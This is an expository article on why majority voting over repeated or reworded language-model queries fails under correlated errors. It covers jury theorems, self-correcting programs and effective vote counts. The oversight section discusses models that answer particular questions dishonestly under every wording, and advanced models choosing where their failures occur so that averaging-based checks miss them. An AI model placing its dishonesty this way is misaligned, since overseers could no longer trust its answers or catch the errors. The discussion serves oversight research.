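# Correlated errors across reworded questions and the limits of majority voting

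## The practice of asking again and taking the majority answer

A language model writes text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, drawing each token at random according to probabilities it computes for that step. Because the draws are random, the same question can get different answers. A small change of wording can also change the answer. Some of these answers will be wrong, so a common way to make a model more reliable is to ask it the same question several times, often in different words, and return the most frequent answer.

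Majority voting can remove errors that vary at random between attempts, but not *systematic errors*, which recur when someone asks again. If a model gets a long multiplication wrong in one of five attempts, the four correct answers outvote the wrong one. But if the model's training text contained mistakes about geography and the model gives Sydney as the capital of Australia, it will answer "Sydney" to both "What is the capital of Australia?" and "Which city is Australia's capital?", and the vote for Sydney will be unanimous. How much voting helps a model therefore depends on what share of its errors are systematic, which can't be determined from its overall accuracy.

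### Three ways to repeat a query

The simplest way to ask again is to send the model the same prompt and rely on random sampling to vary the answers. The standard version is self-consistency, which Wang, Wei and colleagues (2022) introduced in *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models*. The prompt gets the model to write out its reasoning, called a "chain of thought", before it answers. A program samples many such chains (40 in the original experiments), discards the reasoning, and returns the most frequent final answer. The rationale is that a hard problem usually has several lines of reasoning that lead to its one right answer, while faulty lines of reasoning are less likely to end at the *same* wrong answer. The method needs no extra training or second model, but it does need answers that a program can match with one another, such as numbers or multiple-choice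 letters. It also needs a temperature above zero. Temperature is the setting that controls how randomly the model picks its tokens, and at zero the model always takes the likeliest token, so repeated runs give nearly identical answers. According to *Boosting Self-Consistency with Ranking* (2026), self-consistency is the most widely used way of choosing among answers that a model generates in parallel.

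Sampling again repeats the same prompt, including any phrase that misleads the model. The user can instead reword the question, keeping its meaning and correct answer the same. Rosales and Miret (2025), in *Diverse LLMs or Diverse Question Interpretations?*, use the term "question interpretation diversity" for having one model answer a yes-or-no question framed in several ways and taking the majority answer. The textbook *Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025) describes a looser version, in which the prompts for a task may differ in their instructions, their worked examples or the order of those examples. People can write the variants by hand or have a language model generate them. Looser variation is more likely to change the question. For example, it would be a mistake to count answers to "Is this drug safe?" and "Does this drug have side effects?" together, because a truthful answer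 to one does not settle the other.

The remaining way is to ask other models the same question, which Rosales and Miret call "model diversity". Models differ in their weights (the numbers that training adjusts) and often somewhat in their training data, so another model may well answer Canberra where the first answers Sydney. *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents* (2026) reports that organisations increasingly use fixed panels of models to check facts, review code and grade the output of other models.

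### Condorcet's jury theorem

In 1785 the French mathematician and philosopher Condorcet gave a mathematical case for majority voting. He considered a group choosing between two options, one of them correct. If every member has the same chance of being right, above one half, and their judgments are statistically independent, then the majority's chance of being right rises towards certainty as the group grows (in steps of two, to avoid ties). The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) compares the voters to tosses of a coin biased towards the truth, where more tosses make it more likely that most come up "correct".

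Five votes are enough to see the effect. Take a model whose *average error rate*, the share of wrong answers over all questions and queries, is 20%. The usual symbol for this rate is ε. Suppose for now that each answer is wrong with probability 0.2 regardless of the question and of the other answers. The majority is wrong when three, four or five of the votes are wrong:

- Exactly three wrong votes can fall in ten different ways, each with probability 0.2³ × 0.8² = 0.00512. Together that makes 5.12%.
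- Exactly four can fall in five ways, each with probability 0.2⁴ × 0.8 = 0.00128, or 0.64% together.
- All five are wrong with probability 0.2⁵, about 0.03%.

The sum is 5.8%. Five queries have cut the error from one answer in five to about one in seventeen. Eleven votes would bring it down to 1.2%, and 21 votes to 0.1%. For any odd number *n* of independent votes the formula is

$$P(\text{majority wrong}) = \sum_{k=(n+1)/2}^{n} \binom{n}{k}\, \varepsilon^{k} (1-\varepsilon)^{n-k}.$$

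The same 20% error rate can also come from a model that always fails on the same questions. If a tester asks each of 100 questions five times, and the model answers 80 of them correctly every time and the other 20 wrongly every time, then 100 of the 500 answers are wrong and ε is still 20%. But the five answers to each question always agree, so the majority answer is the same as the answer to a single query, and it is wrong on 20 questions whether the tester asks each one five times or fifty.

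The two cases differ in their *per-question error rate*, p(x), which is the share of queries about a question x, over samples or rewordings, that the model answers wrongly. The average error rate ε is the average of p(x) over the questions. Where voting removes nearly all errors, p(x) is 0.2 for every question. Where voting doesn't help, p(x) is 1 for a fifth of the questions and 0 for the rest. A test that asks each question once will show about 80% accuracy in both cases. Asking twice is enough to distinguish them, because both answers will be wrong on about 4% of the questions (0.2 × 0.2) in the first case and on 20% in the second.

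When p(x) lies between these extremes, majority voting can increase the error. If a model gets a yes-or-no question wrong 60% of the time, a majority of five independent samples gets it wrong 68% of the time, and taking more samples raises that figure further. With two possible answers, adding votes moves the error rate on a question towards zero if p(x) is below one half and towards 100% if it is above.

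### What independence means for a language model

*Bridging Dependence* (Karge, 2026) lists five assumptions behind Condorcet's result: voters are equally competent, each is likelier to be right than wrong, they vote independently, there are exactly two options, and each voter picks exactly one. Repeated samples from one model on one yes-or-no prompt satisfy most of these almost automatically. The problematic assumptions are that each voter is likelier to be right than wrong and that they vote independently.

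Votes can be correlated even when no voter influences another, because the voters' errors may have a common cause. Jurors who never speak to one another will tend to err in the same direction if they all heard the same lying witness, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy treats such shared influences as the normal condition of real votes. Queries to a language model can be kept from influencing each other better than the members of any human jury can. *Efficient Scalable Oversight via Rewinding* (Guan, Kalai and colleagues, 2026) presents a method of checking AI systems that relies on the fact that whoever controls the model can save its state, ask a question, restore the saved state and ask another, with no memory passing from one to the next. The answers can still be wrong together, because they have shared influences, including the model's weights and everything it absorbed from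 its training text.

Repeated samples of a single prompt are independent if the model's state is reset each time, and each sample is wrong with probability p(x). Across questions whose difficulty is unknown, the errors are dependent, because a wrong first answer suggests that the question may have a high p(x) and so raises the chance that the second answer is also wrong. Condorcet's theorem therefore applies to a single yes-or-no prompt, provided that the model is more likely to answer that prompt rightly than wrongly. An accuracy of 80% over a whole set of questions does not establish this for any particular question, since the model may still be wrong most of the time on some of them.

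People who use voting often know that the independence assumption fails. *Measuring Public Participation in Local Government* (2026), for example, cites Condorcet's theorem to support a vote among three classifiers that sort the speakers at city council meetings, but notes that the three are not independent because they use the same underlying model. *AI Alignment for Digital Democracy* (2026), which concerns models that predict how people would vote, treats independence only as an idealised reference point. Extra runs drive the error towards zero when their noise is independent, but do not help when the runs share an error. Agreement can even do harm if a user takes it as a sign of correctness. *A Survey on Self-Improving Test-Time Intelligence* (2026) warns that additional votes can produce "a confident shared error" when samples are correlated.

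### Majority and plurality

Condorcet's jury had two options, but many questions have more. A *majority vote* returns the answer given by more than half of the queries, while a *plurality vote* returns the most frequent answer. With two possible answers and an odd number of votes, the two rules give the same result. With open-ended answers, the most frequent answer may not have a majority, in which case only the plurality vote returns an answer.

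Suppose a model answers a mathematics problem correctly only 30% of the time, and its wrong answers are spread evenly over ten different numbers, at 7% each. In 100 samples the right answer will get about 30 votes and each wrong answer about seven. A plurality vote will almost certainly return the right answer, although the model is usually wrong, while a strict majority vote will almost certainly return no answer. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) uses the same figure of 30% to explain why voting can help a weak model. But voting helps here only because the wrong answers are spread out. If a common misreading of the problem leads the model to one particular wrong number 40% of the time, that number is likely to win the plurality, and becomes more likely to win as votes are added. The per-question error rate is 70% in both examples, so p(x) alone does not determine the outcome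 of a plurality vote. The outcome also depends on whether any single wrong answer is more frequent than the right one. The jury theorem for several options that Karge uses accordingly replaces the threshold of one half with a requirement that voters on average favour the right option over each rival by some margin.

Wang and colleagues call their method a majority vote, but their formula is the plurality rule. Most experiments described as "majority voting" also use that rule.

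### Why the question arises in AI oversight

People may be unable to directly check the answers of very capable AI systems. One proposal for supervising such systems is debate, in which two AI systems argue about the answer to a question, a human judges the argument, and training rewards the winner. The rules are meant to make honest and correct answers the winning strategy. The theory behind such schemes often guarantees good behaviour on most questions, but not all. Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, count a debate protocol as a success if every equilibrium of the game (roughly, a state in which neither side can do better by changing its strategy) leads to correct answers on *almost* all questions from a given distribution. Actual training would only come close to an equilibrium, so Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025), in *An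 alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, aim to show that the trained system makes mistakes in at most a small fraction of cases. A newer protocol by Li, Xun and colleagues (2026), in *How to Have a Sensitive Debate*, makes honesty the best strategy on each question, though a model whose training stops a little short of that strategy could presumably still answer some questions dishonestly.

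Majority voting across rewordings can remove most of a model's remaining dishonest answers if they occur independently. If a model were dishonest in 1% of its answers, independently each time, a majority of five would be dishonest about once in 100,000 questions. But if the 1% consists of particular questions that the model answers dishonestly under every wording, voting leaves the whole 1% in place. UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, mentions averaging over a large number of outputs as one simple approach for settings where a single dishonest answer could be dangerous, but warns that an advanced model might control where its failures occur. *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight* (Irving, 2025) makes the same distinction between random and systematic errors for the human judges in a debate. Asking often enough deals with random errors, but where the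 judges are systematically wrong, the procedure has to ask them different questions.

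## What the mathematics of self-correction requires of repeated queries

Repeated queries do remove systematic errors in one setting. *Self-Testing/Correcting with Applications to Numerical Problems* (Blum, Luby and Rubinfeld, 1990) considers a program that is wrong on a small share of its inputs and may give the same wrong answer every time it runs on one of them. For a number of numerical functions, the paper shows how to use that program to compute the right answer on *any* input, with a chance of error as small as the user likes. The method ends in a vote over many trials, as self-consistency does. But each trial runs the program on other inputs, chosen at random, and computes the original answer from the outputs, rather than repeating or rewording the original question.

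### Correcting a program that computes a linear function

The simplest case is a linear function, one where f(x + y) = f(x) + f(y). An example is the function that multiplies a number by 7 and keeps only the last two digits, with all sums and differences also reduced to their last two digits (arithmetic "modulo 100"). Suppose a program P computes this function for the inputs 0 to 99 and is wrong only on 38. The right answer is 66, because 7 × 38 = 266, but P returns 60. Its error rate ε is 1%, and running it on 38 again gives 60 again.

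To find f(38), the user can do the following:

1. Draw a random number r between 0 and 99, say 51.
2. Run P on x + r, which is 89. It returns 23, since 7 × 89 = 623.
3. Run P on r. It returns 57, since 7 × 51 = 357.
4. Subtract: 23 − 57 = −34, which is 66 modulo 100.

The result is right because linearity makes f(x + r) − f(r) equal to f(x). The trial fails only if one of its two queries is the bad input, which happens when r is 0 or 38, two of the hundred possible values, or 2%.

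The same reasoning works for any linear function on a finite set of this kind and for any x. The number r is uniformly random, so x + r is too: for every possible value of the sum there is exactly one r that produces it. P therefore errs on each of the two queries with probability ε, and

$$\Pr[\text{trial wrong}] \;\le\; \Pr[P(x+r) \neq f(x+r)] + \Pr[P(r) \neq f(r)] \;=\; 2\varepsilon .$$

The user then repeats the trial with fresh values of r and returns the most common result. With ε = 1% and eleven trials, the majority is wrong only if at least six trials fail:

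$$\sum_{k=6}^{11} \binom{11}{k}\, 0.02^{k} \times 0.98^{11-k} \approx 2.7 \times 10^{-8}.$$

That is about 3 in 100 million for 22 runs of the program, and the figure holds for every input, including 38.

### What the random queries do

The two queries within a trial are far from independent, since x and r determine x + r. The argument still holds because it relies only on the union bound, by which the chance that at least one of two events happens is at most the sum of their separate chances, however the events are related.

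The chances of error add up across the queries in a trial. A trial has to be right more than half the time for the vote to work, so two queries per trial require ε below one quarter. Rubinfeld's lecture notes, *Testing & Correcting Linear Functions*, leave a margin and assume an error rate of at most 1/8. Modular multiplication takes four queries per trial, because the user splits each factor into two random parts and adds the four resulting products. Warmbrand (2003), in *A Guide to Self-Testing/Correcting Pairs*, therefore requires an error rate of at most 1/16, and gives 12 ln(1/β) as the number of trials needed to reduce the chance of a wrong final answer to β. For a chance of one in a million, that means 166 trials, or 664 runs of the program.

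The trials are independent because the user makes the random draws. The proof does not assume that P's errors are scattered or unrelated to each other. An adversary could have chosen the inputs on which P fails, and the wrong answers it returns there, as long as the adversary did so before the user drew r and P answers each query without access to the others. A program with access to both queries could subtract one from the other and recover x. A single query reveals nothing about x, so even a program built to fail on x alone cannot detect from one query that the user wants the answer for x. Feigenbaum and Fortnow, in *On the Random-Self-Reducibility of Complete Sets*, include this requirement in their formal definition of random self-reducibility, where the distribution of each query may depend on the length of the input but not on which input of that length the user cares about. They point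 out that the same property lets a weak private computer use a powerful shared one without revealing its data.

The random draws also let the user rely on the program's average accuracy for any single question. The rate ε is an average over all inputs, so it doesn't determine how often P fails on 38. But each query the user sends is a uniformly random input, whatever x is, so the chance of error on that query is ε even if P always fails on x. A procedure that computes the answer to one question from the answers to other questions, each uniformly random on its own, is called a *random self-reduction*.

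All this assumes that ε is small, and Blum and colleagues also gave a way to check this. The tester draws random x and y and checks whether P(x) + P(y) equals P(x + y), which doesn't require knowing the right answers. Rubinfeld's notes prove that if the check fails for a share δ of pairs, with δ below 1/16, then P agrees with *some* linear function on all but a share 2δ of inputs. That function need not be the intended one, since a program that returns 0 for every input passes every such check. For the function "remainder of x after division by R", Warmbrand adds a second test, which checks whether the program's answer goes up by one when its input does. The all-zero program fails this test. So even here, where the mathematics is most favourable, some outside fact is needed to establish that consistent answers are correct.

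### Which questions have a random self-reduction

Like linear functions, any polynomial of moderate degree has a random self-reduction. Feigenbaum and Fortnow credit Richard Lipton (1991) with the polynomial version of this observation, though an equivalent construction already existed in terms of arithmetic circuits. To evaluate a polynomial of degree d at a point x, the user draws a random line through x and queries the program at d + 1 other points on that line. Along the line the polynomial has only one variable and degree at most d, so the d + 1 values determine it, and the user can calculate its value at x. The arithmetic takes place in a finite field, a number system with finitely many elements, so that each queried point can be uniformly random. A trial fails with probability at most (d + 1)ε.

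Lipton's example was the permanent of a matrix, a relative of the determinant that is much harder to compute. For a ten-by-ten matrix, the permanent has degree 10, so each trial takes eleven queries. The union bound then guarantees that a majority of trials are correct only if ε is below 1/22, about 4.5%.

Many other problems probably lack the property. Feigenbaum and Fortnow proved that NP-complete problems, such as deciding whether some assignment of true and false satisfies a logical formula, have no random self-reduction that fixes all its queries in advance, unless the polynomial hierarchy collapses. This hierarchy is a series of increasingly hard classes of problems, and most complexity theorists believe that its levels are all distinct. Hard problems can still have the property. Computing the permanent is at least as hard as solving any NP-complete problem, but the permanent's algebraic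 structure ties its value at one point to its values at random other points.

### Why rewording the question is not enough

Rewording "What is the capital of Australia?" never produces a question about Brazil or the boiling point of ethanol, so the distribution of the queries depends entirely on the original question x. A random self-reduction rules out this dependence. The chance of error on each query is then the per-question rate p(x), which can be 1 however small ε is.

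Drawing the rewordings independently at random from a large pool gives independent trials, just as the draws of r do, but it doesn't help when the model gets the whole pool wrong, because every draw is then wrong too. A model that always fails on the same 1% of questions therefore keeps that error rate. Eleven trials of a random self-reduction into the same set of questions, with two queries per trial, would reduce it to 3 in 100 million.

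To apply self-correction to the question about Australia, the user would need a formula that turns the answers to randomly chosen other questions into the name of Australia's capital. No such formula exists for most of what people ask language models, but arithmetic is an exception. A user who wants a long product could split both factors at random and ask for the four smaller problems in separate sessions. This should work even if the model always gets the original product wrong, provided it fails on fewer than one in eight random products of that size. Changing the wording from "What is their product?" to "What do you get if you multiply these two numbers?" offers no such protection, because the factors stay the same.

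The division bug in Intel's early Pentium chips shows that a low average error rate doesn't rule out consistent failure on a particular input. Pratt (2005) explains in *Anatomy of the Pentium Bug* that the designers inadvertently left five entries out of a table the chip used for division. This caused one error in every 9 billion random double-precision divisions. But an affected pair of numbers leads to the same missing entry each time, so repeating the division doesn't help. The numbers people actually divided weren't random, either. In *Vaughan R. Pratt's Pentium Chain Reaction*, Pratt describes a test program that was written without reference to which pairs were bad, yet produced errors about a thousand times sooner than the random model predicts. Blum and Wasserman (1996), in *Reflections on the Pentium division bug*, suggested building checkers and correctors into hardware and software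 to guard against such errors.

Theoretical work on language models sometimes avoids the difficulty by assumption. *Token Complexity Theory for AI-Augmented Computing* (2026) defines a class of models that answer *every* yes-or-no question correctly with probability at least 1/2 + η, for some fixed η > 0, and independently on each call. Voting works for such a model because the condition puts p(x) below one half on every question. The paper also presents a stronger condition, which includes this one, as a target for language models.

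### Oracles that repeat their mistakes

A separate line of research studies algorithms that get answers from an *oracle*, a source whose workings the algorithm can't inspect. It assumes that repeating a question is useless because the oracle always returns the same answer, right or wrong. *Towards a Query-Optimal and Time-Efficient Algorithm for Clustering with a Faulty Oracle* (2021) gives the usual name for this, "persistent noise".

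Sorting shows how much majority voting depends on independent errors. Suppose an algorithm sorts n items by comparing pairs, and each comparison is wrong with some probability p below one half. If repeated comparisons err independently, the algorithm can repeat each one a number of times proportional to log n and take the majority. *Optimal Bounds for Noisy Sorting* (2023) notes that any standard sorting method will then succeed with high probability. *Noisy sorting without resampling* (Braverman and Mossel, 2007) allows only one answer per pair and looks for the ordering that contradicts the fewest answers. No algorithm can be sure of the exact order in this setting, because when two items are neighbours in the true order, comparisons with other items give no information about which of the two comes first. Only their single direct comparison does, and it is wrong with probability p.

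Mazumdar and Saha (2017), in *Clustering with Noisy Queries*, studied how to sort records into groups by asking questions of the form "Do these two records describe the same thing?" Their main motive was crowdsourcing, where companies pay large numbers of online workers to answer such questions. In their experiments on data from Amazon Mechanical Turk, taking the majority answer from several workers, the obvious remedy for carelessness, sometimes increased the errors. *Query K-means Clustering and the Double Dixie Cup Problem* (2018) offers a plausible reason why different workers repeat a mistake: non-experts often take their answers from the same source, such as the first result of a Google search.

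Under persistent noise, an algorithm can use different questions that bear on the same fact. To decide whether a record belongs to a group, it can compare the record with eleven known members of the group. If each comparison is wrong with probability p = 0.2, independently of the others, the majority is wrong only about 1.2% of the time. Repeating a single comparison eleven times would leave the error at 20%. Mazumdar and Saha proved that sorting n records into k groups takes at least on the order of nk/(1 − 2p)² questions, and found an algorithm that needs at most about log n times as many.

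The weak point is the assumption that errors on different pairs are independent. *Query K-means Clustering and the Double Dixie Cup Problem* calls this assumption unrealistic and makes it only because the analysis would be intractable without it. Blum and colleagues don't need it, because their user draws questions at random from the whole set of inputs. An algorithm that compares a record with others that are probably related to it can't choose its questions that way, and if the record is misleading, all eleven comparisons may be wrong together.

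Gui and Shen (2026), in *How Much Does One Wrong Answer Cost?*, apply a model of this kind to language models, with one fixed potential answer per question and independent errors between questions. They show that links between questions can also spread an error. Suppose A, B and C are three citations of one publication, and the language model correctly judges A and B to be the same but wrongly judges B and C to be different. A program that saves queries by drawing inferences will conclude that A and C are different too, so the output contains two errors but is perfectly consistent. The order of the questions affects how many errors result. When errors are rare, comparing one record with all the others first keeps the expected number of errors below twice the number expected from asking about every pair.

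The same links can correct errors if the program asks about all the pairs and picks the consistent grouping that contradicts the fewest answers. If four citations refer to one publication and one of the six pairwise answers is wrong, the true grouping contradicts one answer and every other grouping contradicts at least two. The extra reliability comes from the other five answers, each of which had a separate chance of being right.

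### Reliability amplification and security amplification

The user could also keep the question the same and randomise who answers it. In 2016 the AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano proposed a scheme of this kind called *reliability amplification*, which combines many answers of limited reliability into one of higher reliability. He was interested in building capable systems out of many weaker AI agents, and saw that failures would accumulate. If ten agents each fail 1% of the time and any one failure spoils the result, the team fails almost 10% of the time. Each step that combines agents in this way would therefore need some way to bring the failure rate back down.

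Christiano proposes drawing three agents at random, letting them confer, having each propose an action, and then having them vote on which proposals they approve of. He assumes that each agent is adversarial with probability ε and otherwise benign. If two benign agents can always recognise each other's good proposals, the vote goes wrong only when at least two of the three agents are adversarial, which has probability 3ε² − 2ε³. For ε = 1%, that is about 3 in 10,000. Christiano describes reducing the failure probability to the order of ε² as the best case. When there are many acceptable answers, benign agents may fail to agree on one, and the gain could then be much smaller or vanish. The agents also need to have similar ability, since an adversarial agent much cleverer than the other two might persuade them to approve a bad proposal.

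The calculation depends on what "benign" means. One reader of Christiano's proposal objected that the scheme seems to need a small chance of failure on *every* input, since voting raises the failure rate on a question that most agents get wrong. Christiano confirmed that a benign policy (an agent's whole way of responding to inputs) has to be benign on all inputs. His ε is therefore the chance of drawing a bad agent, not the share of questions on which a given agent goes wrong. The reader then asked how a failure could be all-or-nothing and independent of the input, which is a fair question about a trained model. Repeated runs of one model would fit Christiano's assumption if each run were randomly good or bad from the start, regardless of the question. If failure depends on the question instead, the runs all fail on the same questions, and voting over three is no better than running the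 model once.

Christiano treated failures that depend on the input as a separate problem, which he called *security amplification*. The aim is to make bad inputs harder to find. He thought this difficulty was a more meaningful measure than the share of random inputs that are bad. The Pentium division bug supports his choice, because it affected very few random inputs, yet anyone who knew of a failing input could trigger it at will.

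His candidate solution was "meta-execution", in which no agent looks at the whole input. Each agent sees a small piece, or an abstract description whose parts other agents hold, and they build up an answer by exchanging messages. Suppose an agent fails whenever it reads a certain phrase. If the system breaks the text into single words and passes along descriptions of their meaning, perhaps no agent will see the whole phrase. The agents can also choose their own wording partly at random, so an attacker can't easily make the phrase reappear inside the system.

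Meta-execution resembles a random self-reduction in that the system answers a dangerous question by using other queries. But it doesn't guarantee that these smaller queries are uniformly random, or even typical of the inputs on which someone has measured the agent's reliability. A flaw in how the agent judges a single step of an argument could also survive any amount of splitting. Christiano later added a note that meta-execution can't work on its own, though he still found the basic approach plausible.

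## How correlated errors change the result of a vote

Most questions have no random self-reduction, so a user who doubts an answer can usually only ask the question again, in the same or different words, and take a majority vote.

### The limit of a growing vote

As votes on a question with two possible answers accumulate, the share of wrong votes settles near the per-question error rate p(x), so the majority ends up right if p(x) is below one half and wrong if it is above. *Odds Law* (2026) shows that after n votes, the chance that the majority differs from this eventual result is at most exp(−2n(p(x) − ½)²). This bound falls below 1% after 27 votes when p(x) = 0.2, but takes about 920 votes when p(x) = 0.45.

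Over a set of questions, the error rate of a very large vote is therefore the share of questions with p(x) above one half. A question that the model gets wrong 51% of the time adds as much to this error rate as one it always gets wrong. Questions at exactly one half count for half, because the vote on them is still a coin toss. Liu (2026), in *Two Calls, Two Moments, and the Vote-Accuracy Curve of Repeated LLM Inference*, derives this limit in terms of accuracy.

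The average error rate ε limits how many such questions there can be. Each question with p(x) of at least one half adds at least half an error to the average, so their share can't exceed 2ε:

$$\Pr\left[p(x) \ge \tfrac12\right] \;\le\; \frac{\mathbb{E}[p(x)]}{1/2} \;=\; 2\varepsilon .$$

A majority can be wrong only if at least half the votes are wrong. If the average error rate of the votes is at most ε, this can happen on at most a fraction 2ε of the questions. The bound follows from Markov's inequality and also holds for small votes and dependent votes. *Chebyshev-Cantelli PAC-Bayes-Bennett Inequality for the Weighted Majority Vote* (2021) describes the bound as well known but says its drawback is that it ignores correlations between the voters' errors.

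Voting can nearly double the error. If p(x) is 0.51 on 39% of questions and 0 on the rest, a single query is wrong 20% of the time and a very large vote 39% of the time. The error approaches that limit slowly, reaching only 21% with eleven votes and about 29% with 1,001. It rises faster when the model is more consistently wrong on the questions it misses. If p(x) is 0.7 on two sevenths of the questions and 0 on the rest, the single-query error ε is again 20%, but eleven votes raise it to 26%, close to its limit of 29%.

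Liu's analysis also applies to rewordings if each query uses a wording drawn independently from a fixed pool. In that case, p(x) is the average error probability across the pool. Suppose the original wording always misleads the model, but seven in ten rewordings always get the right answer and the rest never do. Drawing from the rewordings lowers p(x) from 1 to 0.3, and the vote succeeds. If only four in ten get the right answer, p(x) is 0.6 and the vote fails. Rewording can also make a vote fail that would have succeeded, if the original wording was clear and most of the alternatives are not.

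In *Epistemic Democracy with Defensible Premises* (2013), Franz Dietrich and Kai Spiekermann assume that human votes are independent only once everything the voters have in common, such as the evidence they all saw, is fixed. Some problems are then misleading, and most voters get them wrong. As the group grows, the chance that its majority is right approaches the chance that the problem isn't misleading, which is usually below 1. Larger groups are guaranteed to do no worse than smaller ones if, for every margin, voters are at least as likely to face a problem on which their accuracy is above one half by that margin as one on which it is below one half by that margin. Liu (2026) proves in *When Can Voting Help, Hurt, or Change Course?* that, under the same condition, adding votes from repeated model queries doesn't lower the majority's accuracy.

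### Why independent draws look correlated

Draws that are independent for each single question become correlated when a tester pools the questions. Suppose the tester picks a question at random and asks it twice. For a given question x, both answers are wrong with probability p(x)², so over all questions this happens with probability E[p(x)²]. Unrelated errors would coincide with probability ε². The difference between the two is the variance of p(x). Dividing it by ε(1 − ε), the variance of a single right-or-wrong result, gives the error correlation:

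$$\rho \;=\; \frac{\mathbb{E}[p(x)^2]-\varepsilon^2}{\varepsilon(1-\varepsilon)} \;=\; \frac{\operatorname{Var}(p(x))}{\varepsilon(1-\varepsilon)} .$$

ρ is 0 if p(x) is the same for every question, and 1 if p(x) is always either 0 or 1. Two queries per question are enough to estimate ρ. For example, if one answer in five is wrong and both answers are wrong on 8.8% of the questions, ρ is (0.088 − 0.04) / 0.16 = 0.3.

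Software engineers worked out the same relation in the 1980s while studying a scheme in which several teams write the same program separately and a computer takes a vote on the outputs. Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Multiversion Software Subject to Coincident Errors*, considered the probability that a randomly chosen team's program fails on a given input. If that probability varies because some inputs are harder for everybody, two programs will fail together more often than their average failure rates suggest, even if the teams never spoke to each other. The excess is the variance of the failure probability across inputs. If most of the programs fail on enough of the inputs, the vote can be less reliable than a single program.

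Knight and Leveson (1986) tested the independence assumption in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multiversion Programming*. Students at two universities wrote 27 versions of one program from the same specification, and the researchers ran each version on a million random inputs. Individually the programs were very good, and six never failed. But at least two versions failed together on 1,255 inputs, far more than independent failures would produce.

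A high ρ does not prove that voters influenced each other. Bertalanič and Fortuna (2026), in *The Ringelmann Effect in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, tried to separate influence from shared difficulty. They ran 30 copies of a small language model on hard multiple-choice questions for three rounds. In one version, each copy saw other copies' answers to unrelated questions, which gave it no information about its own question. The correlation of the copies' results was 0.79, but it fell to 0.04 after an adjustment for the difficulty of each question, estimated from the first round. When the copies saw each other's answers to the same question, the correlation was 0.92 before the adjustment and 0.74 after it.

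### The effective number of votes

Correlation makes the share of wrong votes vary more. Each vote has variance ε(1 − ε), and each pair of votes has covariance ρε(1 − ε). The variance of the average of N votes is the sum of N variances and N(N − 1) covariances, divided by N²:

$$\operatorname{Var}(\text{share wrong}) \;=\; \frac{\varepsilon(1-\varepsilon)}{N}\,\bigl[1+(N-1)\rho\bigr].$$

For independent votes the factor in brackets is 1. The average of N correlated votes therefore varies as much as the average of

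$$N_{\text{eff}} \;=\; \frac{N}{1+(N-1)\rho}$$

independent ones. This is the effective number of votes. The statistician Leslie Kish popularised the correction in *Survey Sampling* (1965), for surveys that interview several people from the same place, who tend to resemble each other.

At ρ = 0.3, eight votes count as 8 / 3.1 = 2.6 independent votes. A hundred count as about 3.3, close to the maximum of 1/ρ for any number of votes. The equivalent number of independent votes can be even lower in practice. *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025) reports results from language models that rated the same items ten times. Across 21 combinations of model and prompt, ρ ranged from 0.50 to 0.93, and the ten ratings were equivalent to between 1.07 and 1.81 independent ones. Even for the least correlated model, going from ten ratings to twenty would raise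 that number only from 1.81 to 1.89.

A vote of a hundred can be much better than a vote of three even when the effective number of votes is small. The effective number measures how precisely the votes estimate ε, the average error rate over all questions. Asking one question a hundred times reveals little about that average, just as interviewing one household a hundred times reveals little about the opinion of a town. A majority vote only has to show whether p(x) is above or below one half for the question at hand, and for that purpose the hundred draws are independent, so each one adds information.

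### Similar correlation, opposite results

Four hypothetical models, each wrong about 20% of the time, illustrate the difference. The column for the normal approximation shows the limiting error predicted from ε and ρ alone, by a method that Bertalanič and Fortuna use.

| Per-question error rate | ρ | Highest effective number | Error with 11 votes | Error with 101 votes | Limiting error | Normal approximation |
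|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 on every question | 0 | unlimited | 1.2% | about 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 1 on a fifth of questions, 0 on the rest | 1 | 1 | 20% | 20% | 20% | 23% |
| 0.51 on 39% of questions, 0 on the rest | 0.39 | 2.6 | 21% | 23% | 39% | 11% |
| 0.45 on four ninths of questions, 0 on the rest | 0.31 | 3.2 | 16% | 7% | 0% | 9% |

The models with error rates of 0.51 and 0.45 on their hard questions would be difficult to tell apart by ρ or by the effective number of votes. But a large enough majority vote nearly doubles the first model's errors and removes all of the second's.

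Liu calculated the exact range of limiting errors possible for a given ε and ρ. With ε = 20% and ρ = 0.3, the limiting error can be anything from 0 to 35%. At ρ = 0.375 it can be anything from 0 to 40%, which is the whole range that Markov's inequality allows, so knowing ρ doesn't narrow it. A model can have this ρ when p(x) is very close to one half on 40% of the questions and 0 on the rest. The limiting error is then 0 if p(x) is 0.499 on those questions and 40% if it is 0.501. ρ narrows the range much only near its extremes. At ρ = 0.05 the limiting error is at most 8%, and at ρ = 0.8 it is between 14% and 26%.

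Small votes are more predictable. For three votes, Liu proves that the range of possible error rates is never wider than 12.5 percentage points. With ε = 20% and ρ = 0.3, the error rate must lie between 12% and 19%. If a tester asks each question twice and exactly one answer is wrong more than twice as often as both are, three votes are certain to beat one. At an error rate of 20%, this condition holds when ρ is below 0.375.

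Adding votes can reduce the error at first and then increase it. Suppose p(x) is 0.04 on 65% of questions and 0.51 on the other 35%. One query is wrong 20.4% of the time, and five votes reduce this to 18.2%. But the error is back to 20.3% with 101 votes, reaches about 26% with 1,001, and approaches 35% as more are added. The first few votes correct occasional errors on the easy questions, while later votes slowly make the wrong answer more likely to win on the questions where p(x) is 0.51. This model's ρ is 0.31, the same as for the model in the table whose error falls to zero. In his other paper, Liu shows that accuracy can change direction any number of times as votes are added, even infinitely often.

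An effective number of votes indicates how redundant the voters are, but not how accurate their majority is. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026), for example, summarises a panel of nine language-model judges with such a number, which would need the panel's majority accuracy beside it. The formula is also limited when the voters are different models. *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?* (2026) notes that it directly compares the variances of the raw average error only if the voters' errors all have the same variance.

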